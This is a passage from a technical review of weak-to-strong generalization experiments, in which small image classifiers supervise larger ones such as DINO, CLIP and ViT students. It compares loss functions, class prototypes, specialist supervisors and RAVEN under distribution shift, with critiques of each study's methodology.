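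Jeon and colleagues also compared two other supervisors and two other students on images. With the small network ResNet-18 as the supervisor, average PGR under naive training was 20.2% for DINO's ViT-S/8 and 27.4% for a large DINOv2 network. With SqueezeNet, another small network, it was 14.2% and 14.3%. The larger student probably has higher ceilings, so the same PGR would mean a larger gain in points. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the ImageNet pairs because Jeon and colleagues give no raw accuracies for these pairings and average over several tasks, most of which involve data unlike the supervisor's training data.

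The most direct test of pretraining holds the architecture fixed and varies only how much pretraining the student has had. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took 154 snapshots from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, and trained each on labels from a supervisor of about 1 billion parameters. The task was to predict which of two answers people had judged more helpful, or an AI model had judged more harmless. Students from the earliest snapshots, such as the first 15 or so of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones did better and better, until the gains leveled off and fluctuated.

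These students were frozen networks with a linear layer on top, as in the AlexNet experiment, so the result is a reasonable guide to what one would find with DINO snapshots. It also shows that a larger architecture isn't enough by itself, at least for those tasks. It doesn't show how much pretraining an image model needs, or whether gains would appear as early. Language models also have the leakage problem that DINO avoids, so some of the improvement across snapshots may come from training on more examples of human judgments.

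Yao and colleagues also found that a snapshot's weak-to-strong performance closely follows the accuracy of a linear probe on its features, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data. (An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that one determines the other exactly.) One would expect the two scores to rise together, because a probe trained on correct labels and a probe trained on weak labels use the same features. The two DINO students fit the same pattern, but two students are too few to estimate how close the relationship is for images.

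### Gains without pretraining

Yao and colleagues call pretraining an essential prerequisite and support this by proving that a student with random starting weights learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. But the proof assumes a task too hard to learn from scratch with the number of examples available. They accept that students can gain without pretraining in other settings, for instance through strong regularization or a more capable architecture.

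*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes such a case for convolutional networks. Its artificial images consist of three patches, two with information about the class and one with pure noise. Some informative patches are easy to learn and some are hard. In a picture of a dog, the face might be easy and the tail hard. Hard patterns come in two opposite versions, like a dark tail on a light background and a light tail on a dark one. The weak supervisor is a linear network. It subtracts from its score for one version whatever it adds for the other, so it is right half the time on images with only hard patterns. The student starts from random weights and has a nonlinear layer, which lets it use separate filters for the two versions.

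The student learns the hard patterns from images that contain both easy and hard patterns, which the supervisor labels correctly because of the easy ones. It can then classify images that contain only hard patterns, even though about half of its labels for those were wrong. This mechanism is the idea behind overlap density in the *Data-Centric Lens* paper, and it doesn't require pretraining.

The student needs the right amount of data and training to beat its supervisor. In one simulation, 40% of the images had only easy patterns, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. A supervisor that gets every image with an easy pattern right and guesses on the rest would score 85%, and the actual supervisor scored 85.1%. With 75 images, the student memorized the labels and did no better than its supervisor. With 2,000, it also memorized the labels, including the wrong ones, but still beat the supervisor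 on new images. With 20,000, it was almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it fitted the wrong labels. Oh and colleagues prove the early success but explain the later decline only informally. Moniri and Hassani describe a similar finding by Medvedev and colleagues, in which a wide network with random, untrained features beats a narrower one only if its training stops early.

Oh and colleagues then tried images closer to real ones, made from handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 through 9 to 2% of their brightness, surrounded each digit with noise, and put two digits side by side, both even or both odd. The networks had to classify each pair as even or odd. A small network trained on 500 correctly labeled pairs supervised a convolutional network with random starting weights.

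| Training pairs for the student | Supervisor accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1 | 84.6 | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts for students that train for a long time. But these are averages of five runs, and the student's accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so only the gain at 1,000 pairs is reasonably clear. Oh and colleagues also altered the digits to match their theory. They report no ceiling, so we can't calculate a PGR to compare with the ImageNet results.

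Other researchers report gains for students trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Noisy Student's networks also started from random weights, but they fell below their teachers when they trained on pseudo-labels alone. So pretraining isn't strictly necessary, but training without it doesn't reliably work. A convolutional network can learn to tell odd digits from even ones using a thousand noisy examples. Learning 1,000 kinds of object from 40 photographs of each is much harder, and a ViT-B/8 with random initial weights would probably do badly at it even with correct labels. Neither Burns and colleagues nor Jeon and colleagues report training such a model.

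## Small image classifiers teaching larger ones: losses, prototypes and specialised teachers

Even with careful tuning, the ViT-B/8 student that learned from AlexNet's labels stayed almost eight points below its ceiling. Researchers have tried several ways to narrow such gaps in image classification. One group changed the loss so that the student can depart from its supervisor's labels more on some images than on others. Another initialized the student's classifier using what a vision-language model has learned about the class names. A third replaced the single supervisor with several specialists. A student trained directly on weak labels often beats its supervisor anyway, so each method must outperform this naive training to be worth using.

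### A different weight for every image

The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues mixes the weak label and the student's own prediction in the same proportion for every image, so someone has to choose that proportion. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, proposed an adaptive confidence loss that computes it separately for each image:

$$L = (1-\beta(x))\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \beta(x)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)$$

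$$\beta(x) = \frac{\exp \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)}{\exp \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big) + \exp \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_w(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's predicted probabilities, $f_w(x)$ is the weak label, $\hat f(x)$ is the student's most likely class and $\hat f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's most likely class. The weight $\beta(x)$ controls how much the student learns from its own prediction. Guo and colleagues want this weight to be high when the student is confident and low when it isn't.

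The printed formula does the opposite. Suppose the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.05, while the supervisor's label is "dog". The cross-entropy against a single class is minus the logarithm of that class's probability, so its exponential is 1 divided by the probability. That gives

$$\beta = \frac{1/0.9}{1/0.9 + 1/0.05} = \frac{1.11}{21.11} \approx 0.05 .$$

The loss puts 95% of the weight on the supervisor's label, even though the student is 90% sure that the picture shows a cat. In general, if the student gives its own top class probability $p_s$ and the supervisor's top class probability $p_w$, the formula simplifies to $\beta = p_w/(p_s+p_w)$. Since $p_s \ge p_w$, $\beta$ cannot exceed one half, and it shrinks as the student becomes more confident. Adding a minus sign before each cross-entropy would change 0.05 to 0.95 and match the description, so the formula may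 contain a misprint.

Guo and colleagues plot $\beta$ at four stages of training and find that it is exactly 0.5 for more and more images. This doesn't settle the question, because with or without the minus sign, $\beta$ is 0.5 whenever the two models choose the same class.

If the experiments did use the printed formula, the loss works differently from its description. When the two models agree, the target is the average of the weak label and a label that gives their shared answer a probability of 1, so a probability of 0.6 for "cat" becomes 0.8. When they disagree, the loss mostly trains the student to follow the supervisor. Sharpening the labels on which the models agree could still help a little, since those labels are probably more accurate than the rest.

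### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

In one set of experiments, the teacher provides all the student's labels. The first five pairs in the table are CIFAR-100 classifiers, and their students start from random weights. The last pair is on ImageNet, where the student is a ViT-B pretrained to fill in hidden patches of unlabeled ImageNet photographs. "Naive" is ordinary distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. All figures are percentages, and the PGRs are calculated from the scores.

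| Teacher → student | Teacher | Naive | Original confidence loss | Adaptive loss | Ceiling | PGR, adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1 → ResNet32x4 | 72.40 | 77.92 | 78.25 | 78.48 | 79.90 | 81 |
| ShuffleNet-V1 → WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 76.45 | 76.37 | 76.66 | 77.20 | 89 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 → ResNet32x4 | 74.44 | 78.27 | 78.81 | 79.04 | 79.90 | 84 |
| MobileNet-V2 → VGG13 | 66.85 | 72.13 | 72.51 | 72.93 | 75.26 | 72 |
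| MobileNet-V2 → ResNet-50 | 66.85 | 73.32 | 74.48 | 74.67 | 80.43 | 58 |
| ResNet-50 → ViT-B (ImageNet) | 80.36 | 82.32 | 82.38 | 82.51 | 83.53 | 68 |

Every student beat its teacher, and the adaptive loss gave the best result in every comparison, but most of the gain came from naive training. On CIFAR-100, students trained with the adaptive loss beat their teachers by 5.8 points on average, while naive students beat them by 5.0. The adaptive loss beat the original confidence loss by about 0.3 points, or 30 of the 10,000 test images. Guo and colleagues average three runs but don't report the spread between them, so the consistent order across pairs is better evidence for the adaptive loss than any single difference.

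The results were similar on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species. The same ViT-B, learning from a teacher that scored about 67.4%, reached 71.99% with the adaptive loss and 71.57% with naive training. Its ceiling was 75.28%.

Guo and colleagues also tried two older methods that make the student copy more than the teacher's answers. FitNet trains the student to match the teacher's internal features, and the other method trains it to match the relations between the teacher's outputs for different images. Both did worse than naive training in all these pairs. This makes sense if the teacher's features are worse than the ones the student would learn without copying them.

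The adaptive loss has its own setting, a temperature that softens the probabilities before the loss compares them. Guo and colleagues varied this temperature from 0.1 to 8 and the original loss's fixed weight from 0.1 to 0.9, and found that the temperature affected the results less. This helps in weak-to-strong training, where there are no correct labels to tune on. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) later used a confidence loss with an adaptive weight to train a model on 700,000 machine-labeled video pairs.

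### Did the teachers label their own training images?

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor normally labels examples it did not train on. Guo and colleagues don't describe such a split. Their teacher and student both seem to have trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-100 images, as is usual in distillation.

If so, the teachers had probably memorized some of the correct answers, which would make their labels more accurate than their scores on new images suggest, such as ShuffleNet-V1's 72.40%. Some of each student's gain would then come from these memorized answers.

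This leakage could also explain why these students gained several points starting from random weights, while the students in Noisy Student did worse than their teachers when trained only on pseudo-labels. Noisy Student's teachers labeled new images, so they could not pass on memorized answers. But those images also came from a different source than the test images, so leakage may not be the whole explanation.

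The ImageNet pair has the same problem, since the teacher's training and the student's pretraining and final training apparently all used the same 1.28 million photographs. The leak is probably smaller because a network can't memorize that many photographs as easily. Guo and colleagues could settle this by reporting their teachers' accuracy on the images those teachers labeled.

### Students that also see correct labels

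Guo and colleagues' claim that their approach surpasses fine-tuning strong models on whole datasets holds only in experiments where the student trains on both the correct labels and the teacher's labels. Trained this way, the ViT-B student reached 83.86% on ImageNet, compared with 83.53% from correct labels alone and 82.51% without correct labels.

| Teacher → student | Correct labels only | Plus naive distillation | Plus adaptive loss |
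|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1 → ResNet32x4 (CIFAR-100) | 79.90 | 80.19 | 80.99 |
| MobileNet-V2 → ResNet-50 (CIFAR-100) | 80.43 | 78.64 | 80.98 |
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-34 (ImageNet) | 73.47 | 73.68 | 74.16 |
| MobileNet-V1 → ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 76.22 | 76.52 | 76.94 |
| ResNet-50 → ViT-B (ImageNet) | 83.53 | 83.62 | 83.86 |

These gains show that a worse model can slightly improve a better one that already has the correct labels. The teacher's probabilities contain information that a label lacks, such as that a particular cat looks a bit like a fox. But copying a much worse teacher harms the student. With MobileNet-V2 teaching ResNet-50, naive distillation lowered the student's accuracy by 1.8 points, a drop that the adaptive loss avoided.

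*Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* instead uses weak teachers to speed up training. It adds a weaker teacher's labels to normal training at the start and drops them once the student has passed the teacher. On ImageNet, the student reached 65% accuracy in 4.8 times fewer passes through the data. We can learn little from either experiment about supervising a model without correct labels, because the student here never depends on the teacher.

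Guo and colleagues also tested the loss on deliberately corrupted training labels. One kind of corruption followed a pattern, such as labeling trucks as automobiles. With these labels, a weak teacher and the adaptive loss raised a larger student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.80% to 75.61% but made no difference on CIFAR-10.

### Class prototypes for CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and captions into vectors. Its training pulls the vector of each image toward the vector of its caption. CLIP can therefore classify an image with no further training, by encoding texts such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and choosing the one whose vector is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification.

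Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, used CLIP as the student, with ordinary image classifiers as supervisors. Their method, class prototype learning, keeps one vector $C_i$ for each class $i$. The vector starts as CLIP's text embedding of "a photo of a" followed by the class name. For an image with embedding $r$, the method computes

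$$z_i = \frac{C_i \cdot r}{\|C_i\|\,\|r\|}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. Training then moves the prototypes so that these probabilities match the supervisor's:

$$L = \sum_i p_i^{w} \log \frac{p_i^{w}}{p_i},$$

where $p_i^w$ is the supervisor's probability for class $i$, softened with the same temperature. The image encoder stays frozen, and the text encoder has no further role after it supplies the starting vectors.

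The loss is ordinary distillation, and the student learns one prototype vector per class on top of frozen features, much like a linear probe. The main difference is that the prototypes start as CLIP's zero-shot classifier, so the weak labels only adjust it. A linear probe usually starts from random weights and has to learn every class from the weak labels.

The main test uses DomainNet, which has pictures of 345 kinds of object in six styles, from photographs to quick doodles. Li and colleagues treat each style as a separate task. The supervisor learns from correct labels on the training images, then labels most of the official test images, which it has not seen, and the student trains on these newly labelled images. For Clipart, the student has about 9,300 training images, or 27 per class. The table gives accuracy in percent for the supervisor, four students with a linear probe, the prototype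 student and the ceiling.

| Style | Supervisor | Probe, cross-entropy | Probe, distillation | Probe, original confidence loss | Probe, adaptive loss | Prototypes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 67.15 | 66.97 | 70.69 | 67.41 | 70.68 | 73.10 | 74.27 |
| Infograph | 31.71 | 30.55 | 35.78 | 18.37 | 33.78 | 46.14 | 50.84 |
| Painting | 67.90 | 64.90 | 68.28 | 66.92 | 67.86 | 71.80 | 72.24 |
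| Quickdraw | 46.70 | 45.59 | 48.15 | 30.59 | 47.80 | 47.96 | 49.92 |
| Real | 85.10 | 82.69 | 83.66 | 84.00 | 83.84 | 85.41 | 85.34 |
| Sketch | 52.26 | 55.28 | 59.88 | 56.79 | 60.18 | 64.01 | 66.64 |

The prototype student beat its supervisor in every style and recovered 75% to 90% of the performance gap in four of them. In the Real style, the gap was only 0.24 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 130% is meaningless.

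The ordinary probe trained with cross-entropy did worse than its supervisor in five of the six styles, but the probe trained with distillation on the same features did better than the supervisor in five of the six. This is probably because cross-entropy, as Li and colleagues describe it, uses only the top class of each label, while distillation uses all the probabilities. A supervisor that misclassifies an infographic may still give the right class its second-highest probability. "Naive training" can therefore refer to quite different baselines, and a new method can look much better against one than against the other.

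With the original confidence loss, accuracy collapsed to 18.37% on Infograph and was also poor on Quickdraw. Combining the loss with prompt tuning, which learns a few extra vectors to put before each class name, gave 20.97% on Infograph. The student probably reinforced its own early mistakes. A supervisor that is right less than a third of the time gives a new probe little to start from, and the loss then rewards the probe for agreeing with its own guesses. The adaptive loss did not collapse, which would fit the printed formula, where the student's guess never gets more than half the weight. But it didn't beat plain distillation. With a probe, it averaged 60.7% over the six styles, compared with 61.1% for plain distillation.

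### How much CLIP already knew

On Infograph, the prototype student scored 14.4 points above its supervisor. Li and colleagues don't report CLIP's zero-shot accuracy in any of their comparisons, although measuring it requires no training. Without it, their results show that the student is better than the supervisor but not how much it learned from the supervisor. For example, the weak labels added about one point on Infograph if CLIP's zero-shot accuracy there is 45%, but 16 points if it is 30%.

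The result on Quickdraw, a style made up of doodles, suggests that CLIP already had much of the accuracy before it was trained on the weak labels. Li and colleagues say that CLIP's zero-shot ability is poor on this style. The prototypes gained only 1.3 points over the supervisor there and did slightly worse than a probe with distillation. If the method worked mainly by extracting information from weak labels, it should have kept more of its advantage on Quickdraw.

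The other is a test on Clipart with five supervisors of very different quality.

| Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Probe, distillation | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CvT-13 | 51.33 | 65.89 | 71.91 |
| ResNet-18 | 55.22 | 66.80 | 72.25 |
| ResNet-26 | 57.20 | 67.26 | 71.84 |
| ResNet-34 | 59.96 | 68.53 | 72.06 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 69.47 | 71.53 | 72.47 |

The supervisors differ by 18 points and the prototype students by 0.6. A student that learned mainly from its labels should do noticeably better with better labels, as the probe does. (The paper labels this row with the name of BLIP, a similar vision-language model, but gives CLIP's ceiling, so it is unclear which model was the student.)

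The class names can't be the whole explanation, though, because prompt tuning uses them too, and with distillation it averaged 60.8%, about the same as a probe that doesn't use them. Prompt tuning learns only a few vectors, so it is much less flexible than the prototype method, which can move each class separately. It may also start from a worse point than the plain phrase "a photo of a".

Li and colleagues say in their abstract that the method helps particularly when pretraining is limited, but the Quickdraw result is evidence against this. The gains were also large with bigger versions of CLIP. On Clipart, the supervisor scored 60.78% and the largest student reached 79.45%, just below the student's ceiling of 80.12%. On OfficeHome, a smaller collection of everyday objects, prototypes averaged 75.4%, about two points above the best alternative.

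The description of the test is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the official test images but say they measured final accuracy on the whole test set, which would include images the student had trained on. If they did use the whole set, the ceilings are probably too high, because the ceiling model would have been trained on the correct labels for many test images.

The prototype method is still a reasonable way to build a classifier, because anyone who has CLIP and a flawed supervisor would do well to use what CLIP knows about the class names. But its results are weak evidence about supervising a model on something it can't already do. The DINO students are a cleaner test because they have no class names to work from.

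### Specialized supervisors

Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, tried to improve the supervision itself. They first trained AlexNet's final layer for different lengths of time to produce supervisors of different accuracy for the same DINO student. PGR fell steadily as the supervisors got worse. They reasoned that if no single supervisor comes close to the student, several specialists might still cover the task between them.

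The difficulty is deciding which specialist should label which image. A system that knew the right answer could send each dog photograph to the dog specialist, but then it wouldn't need the specialist. Liu and Alahi use the student's current prediction instead. If $\hat y$ is that prediction for image $x$, they choose the specialist

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \; p(z \mid x)\, p(\hat y \mid x, z),$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is a prior guess about which specialist suits the image, which can be the same for all of them, and $p(\hat y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that specialist $z$ gives to the student's answer. The chosen specialist's own answer becomes the label. For example, if the student takes a malamute for a husky, the photograph still goes to the dog specialist, who may label it correctly.

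Training alternates between the two steps. The student first learns from a single generalist, which is naive training. Its predictions then determine which of two specialists labels each image, and the student trains again on those labels. The process repeats with four specialists and then eight.

Liu and Alahi also discard labels that look wrong. They train a local student on each specialist's images and drop a label if it isn't among the local student's top three classes. They then compare the local student with the general one in the same way. They keep the test lenient because the student's predictions are also unreliable, and it removes only a few labels each round.

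On ImageNet, the supervisors are single-layer classifiers on AlexNet's features, given little training so that they are much weaker than the student. The specialists divide the 1,000 classes into two groups of 500, then four of 250, then eight of 125. The student is a linear probe on DINOv2, trained on 40,000 validation photographs that the supervisors had not seen. With eight specialists and the filter, PGR was more than 15 percentage points higher than with the single generalist. On DomainNet, with one specialist for each of the six styles, the improvement was 17 points with single-class labels and 14 with probabilities. These results are averages of three runs.

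### Where the specialists' advantage comes from

Much of the improvement comes from better labels. With a perfect choice of specialist, label accuracy on ImageNet rose by more than five points each time the number of specialists doubled. The student's choices achieved about two thirds of that gain, or roughly ten points from one supervisor to eight. Liu and Alahi's released code uses the single generalist's accuracy as the baseline for every PGR. The score therefore includes both the improvement in the labels and the student's own gain over them.

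The specialists also had more training on their subjects. In the released scripts, every supervisor trains for about 1,000 batches of 256 images, whether it covers 1,000 classes or 125, so a specialist in 125 classes sees about eight times as many examples of each class as the generalist does. A generalist with eight times the training would be a better baseline for testing whether dividing the work helps, although the difference is somewhat realistic, since human specialists also spend more time on their subject.

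Perfect assignment also overstates how much the specialists have learned. Choosing the right specialist requires knowing which group contains the answer, which rules out seven eighths of the classes. With 1,000 specialists covering one class each, perfect assignment would give 100% accuracy even if the specialists had learned nothing.

When the student assigns images to specialists, it partly determines its own labels, because it selects which eighth of the classes an image belongs to and AlexNet only chooses within that eighth. If the student misclassifies a bear as a dog, the image goes to a specialist trained only on its own group of classes, and the label will almost certainly be wrong. With 1,000 specialists, each label would be the student's own prediction, and the procedure would become self-training. Using eight specialists is somewhere between self-training and ordinary weak supervision.

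The DomainNet experiment is less open to this objection because its specialists are divided by style, and each one covers all 345 classes. Knowing that a picture is a sketch doesn't reveal what it shows. The improvement was about as large as on ImageNet, which is the best evidence that specialization itself helps.

The code also records each student's best test accuracy over all passes through the data, and identifying the best pass requires correct labels. It does the same for the single-supervisor baseline, so the comparison is probably fair, but the absolute scores are a little too high.

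### How much the methods add to naive training

Each of these methods did well in its inventors' own experiments, on different models and data. Jeon and colleagues compared two of them in the setting of the original AlexNet experiment, with ViT-B/8 as the student and ordinary ImageNet photographs. (They were mainly interested in shifted data, where the methods fare differently.)

| Method | Supervisors | Student accuracy (%) | Gain over naive training (points) |
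|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 1 | 66.83 | – |
| Average of several supervisors' labels | 3 | 67.11 | 0.28 |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 1 | 67.88 | 1.05 |
| Original confidence loss | 1 | 68.26 | 1.43 |
| Co-supervised learning | 7 | 68.60 | 1.77 |
| Ceiling | – | 74.49 | 7.66 |

All four methods beat naive training, but even the best closed less than a quarter of the remaining distance to the ceiling. The adaptive loss did slightly worse than the original loss it was meant to improve on, whereas Guo and colleagues found that it did better. A Bayesian method for combining three supervisors scored 49.98%, far worse than any of these and below AlexNet.

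Averaging the labels of three AlexNets added almost nothing. The networks differ only in their random seeds, so they probably make many of the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. This suggests that much of the gap to the ceiling comes from systematic errors. Correcting those errors requires information from supervisors that differ in more than their seeds, or from the student itself.

The confidence losses, the prototypes and the assignment of specialists all use the student's own knowledge to correct or supplement its labels. This works when the student is right more often than its supervisor on the images where they disagree. Otherwise, these methods can do poorly. The original confidence loss was the best single-supervisor method in Jeon and colleagues' comparison, where AlexNet was right 55% of the time, but the worst on Infograph, where the supervisor was right 32% of the time.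 Someone without correct labels would have trouble telling in advance whether the student meets this condition.

Better tuning may matter as much as any of these methods. It probably helped the naive student score 2.6 points higher in the rerun than in 2023, a larger gain than the 1.8 points that the best method added.

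## What happens when the data differ from what the weak model learned

The ImageNet photographs that AlexNet labeled for larger students were the kind of image it had learned from. But people often have to judge less familiar things. A radiologist used to one type of scanner may misread images from another. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later labels or is tested on. Jeon and colleagues found that naive weak-to-strong training often fails under such a shift. A study of video quality found nearly the opposite, that students beat their supervisors only on unfamiliar data. Much of the disagreement probably comes from where the shift occurs.

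### AlexNet on damaged photographs

ImageNet-C is a collection of ImageNet photographs with 19 types of artificial damage, such as blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression. Jeon and colleagues had AlexNet, trained on undamaged photographs, label the damaged ones. For each type of damage, they trained a linear probe on DINO's ResNet-50 with these labels and tested it on other photographs with the same damage. The student was therefore tested on the same kind of image it had trained on, while the supervisor labeled images unlike those in its training data.

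Averaged over two versions of the experiment, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types. PGR was negative on 6 types with the standard AlexNet, and on 14 with AlexNets whose final layer the team had retrained from different random seeds. The table gives some results for the standard AlexNet in percent, and gains in percentage points calculated from the PGRs.

| Damage | AlexNet | Ceiling | PGR | Gain |
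|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 64.0 | 74.0 | 5.7 |
| Saturated colors | 45.7 | 59.7 | 44.4 | 6.2 |
| Brightening | 42.7 | 58.6 | 39.6 | 6.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 40.2 | 52.6 | 19.6 | 2.4 |
| JPEG compression | 37.7 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 1.5 |
| Pixelation | 29.1 | 49.4 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1 | 40.1 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Glass blur | 10.7 | 30.9 | −9.0 | −1.8 |

On ten of the 11 failing types, the average PGR lies between 0 and −3%, so the student roughly matched its supervisor, AlexNet. It failed mainly by not improving on AlexNet, though it had much room to do so. With Gaussian noise, for example, the same probe would have reached 40% accuracy if trained on correct labels.

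With the mildest kinds of damage, such as saturated colors or extra brightness, the student gained slightly more points than on undamaged photographs. PGR still fell, because AlexNet lost more accuracy than the ceiling did, which roughly doubled the gap between them. The gain shrank only when the damage made AlexNet's labels much worse.

Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the failures. AlexNet labels about 5% of the noisy images correctly, which would be enough for a student to learn from, given many images, if the errors were spread evenly over the other 999 classes. So AlexNet's errors are probably systematic, and it may, for example, give many noisy images the same few labels. The small number of images per class may also contribute.

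### New cameras, hospitals and years

Jeon and colleagues also tested three shifts that occur in practice. The tasks were to identify animals in wildlife camera photographs, detect tumors in tissue slides, and classify land use in satellite images. AlexNet trained on correctly labeled images from one set of cameras, hospitals or years, then labeled images from others. The student, a linear probe on DINO's ViT-B/8, trained on 70% of the new images and was tested on another 20%.

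On the new wildlife cameras, naive training raised accuracy from the supervisor's 43.83% to 46.82%, with a ceiling of 94.76%. On slides from new hospitals, it raised accuracy from 66.90% to 67.83%, with a ceiling of 97.93%. On the satellite images, accuracy fell from 26.18% to 25.68%, with a ceiling of 59.72%. The PGRs calculated from these averages are about 6% for the cameras, 3% for the slides and −1.5% for the satellite images.

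The last two changes are too small to distinguish from no change, because the supervisors varied a lot. Jeon and colleagues trained many AlexNets that differed only in their random seeds and hyperparameters. On familiar images, the networks' accuracies stayed within about two points of each other. The standard deviation of their accuracies was 6.6 points on images from new cameras and 5.2 points on images from new hospitals.

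The ceilings show that the student's features were good enough, since a probe trained on DINO's features with correct labels from the new hospital separates tumor from healthy tissue almost perfectly. The experiment doesn't include a probe trained on correct labels from the original hospitals and tested on the new one. If that probe scored above 67.83%, there would be no reason to use AlexNet's labels.

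### RAVEN

Some AlexNets cope with new data much better than others, so Jeon and colleagues proposed RAVEN (robust adaptive weighting), a method that learns which ones to rely on. It starts with several supervisors, usually three, trained from different random seeds. The student first trains only on images that all the supervisors assign to the same class, since those labels are more likely to be right. This warm-up takes 10%, 20% or 50% of the training, and every supervisor counts equally during it.

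The student then trains on all the images, with a weighted average of the supervisors' probabilities as the label:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\Big(f_s(x),\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i f_{w_i}(x)\Big), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i = 1$$

Here $f_s(x)$ is the student's prediction, $f_{w_i}(x)$ is the prediction of supervisor $i$, and $\theta_i$ is that supervisor's weight. Each training step adjusts the student and the weights to lower this loss, while the supervisors stay fixed.

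For a fixed student, the loss is $\sum_i \theta_i C_i$, where $C_i$ measures how poorly the student's predictions match the labels of supervisor $i$. RAVEN therefore shifts weight toward the supervisor that agrees most with the student. If three supervisors have $C_i$ values of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, the weight moves toward the first. The warm-up matters because an untrained student's agreement with a supervisor doesn't indicate how good that supervisor's labels are.

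But a supervisor's agreement with the student is a good guide to its accuracy only if the student starts out roughly right. Jeon and colleagues assume, in explaining why RAVEN finds the best supervisor, that the supervisors' combined prediction is close to the best supervisor's. If two of three supervisors share a mistake, the student will probably learn it and then give those two more weight.

RAVEN usually gave the best supervisor the largest weight, and on satellite images it always did. When another supervisor got the largest weight, the supervisors' accuracies were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points on wildlife images, compared with 7.1 when the best one did. This is a little surprising, since a supervisor that is much better than the rest might seem easier to find. The others may have outvoted it during the warm-up.

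The table shows how much each part of the method contributed. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| | Wildlife | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.83 | 66.90 | 26.18 |
| Naive training | 46.82 | 67.83 | 25.68 |
| Average of three supervisors' labels | 49.56 | 72.18 | 27.54 |
| Average, with warm-up | 49.75 | 74.05 | 27.72 |
| Learned weights, no warm-up | 52.07 | 72.28 | 29.77 |
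| RAVEN, three supervisors | 52.79 | 73.67 | 29.46 |
| RAVEN, five or seven supervisors | 55.46 | 73.45 | 31.85 |
| Naive training on the best supervisor | 53.18 | 73.23 | 28.58 |
| Ceiling | 94.76 | 97.93 | 59.72 |

With three supervisors, RAVEN beat naive training by an average of 5.2 points, 3.0 of which came from averaging the supervisors' labels. Averaging helped much less on ordinary ImageNet photographs, probably because the supervisors disagree less there. Learning how much weight to give each supervisor helped on wildlife and satellite images but not on tissue slides.

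Jeon and colleagues describe the result as a 55% improvement over the best alternative, which is a relative increase in PGR from 10.4% to 16.1%. Even with more supervisors, the student was still 39 points below the ceiling on wildlife images, 24 on tissue slides and 28 on satellite images.

Choosing better among these supervisors would hardly help, mainly because none of them is good on the new data. Jeon and colleagues used correct labels to find the best of the three and trained a student on that supervisor alone. The student recovered 15% of the gap on average, slightly less than RAVEN recovered without those labels.

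RAVEN also gained less when the supervisors differed in more than their seeds. Average PGR was 9.7% with AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet as supervisors, and 10.5% with AlexNets that had each learned from different cameras, hospitals or years. In the second of these tests, the naively trained student scored 48.4% on the wildlife images, below its supervisors' average of 53.8%. On damaged ImageNet photographs, RAVEN beat the supervisor on 17 of the 19 types of damage, but on 15 of those it recovered about 5% of the gap or less.

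### When the label goes with the background

Many datasets contain spurious correlations, in which a feature irrelevant to the label tends to appear with it. For example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a network can score well by recognizing water. The photographs that break the pattern, such as one of a waterbird in a forest, form a minority group.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied how the size of this group affects weak-to-strong training. The group's size can differ between the supervisor's labeled data and the images the student trains on, which is itself a distribution shift.

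A student can pick up the shortcut in two ways. It can learn it from its supervisor's mistakes. A supervisor that judges birds entirely by their background will mislabel every image that breaks the usual pattern, so 5% of the labels will be wrong if 5% of the student's images break it, and half will be wrong if half do. All of these errors will follow the background. The student can also learn the shortcut from correct labels if nearly all of its images have typical backgrounds, because those labels also fit the rule "water means waterbird".

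Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified version in which both models are linear regressions on fixed features. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority group's share of the supervisor's labeled data, $\eta_u$ its share of the student's training images and $\eta_t$ its share of the test. The result is simplest when the two models represent the groups in completely different ways and the student has plenty of images. Up to a shared factor, the errors are then

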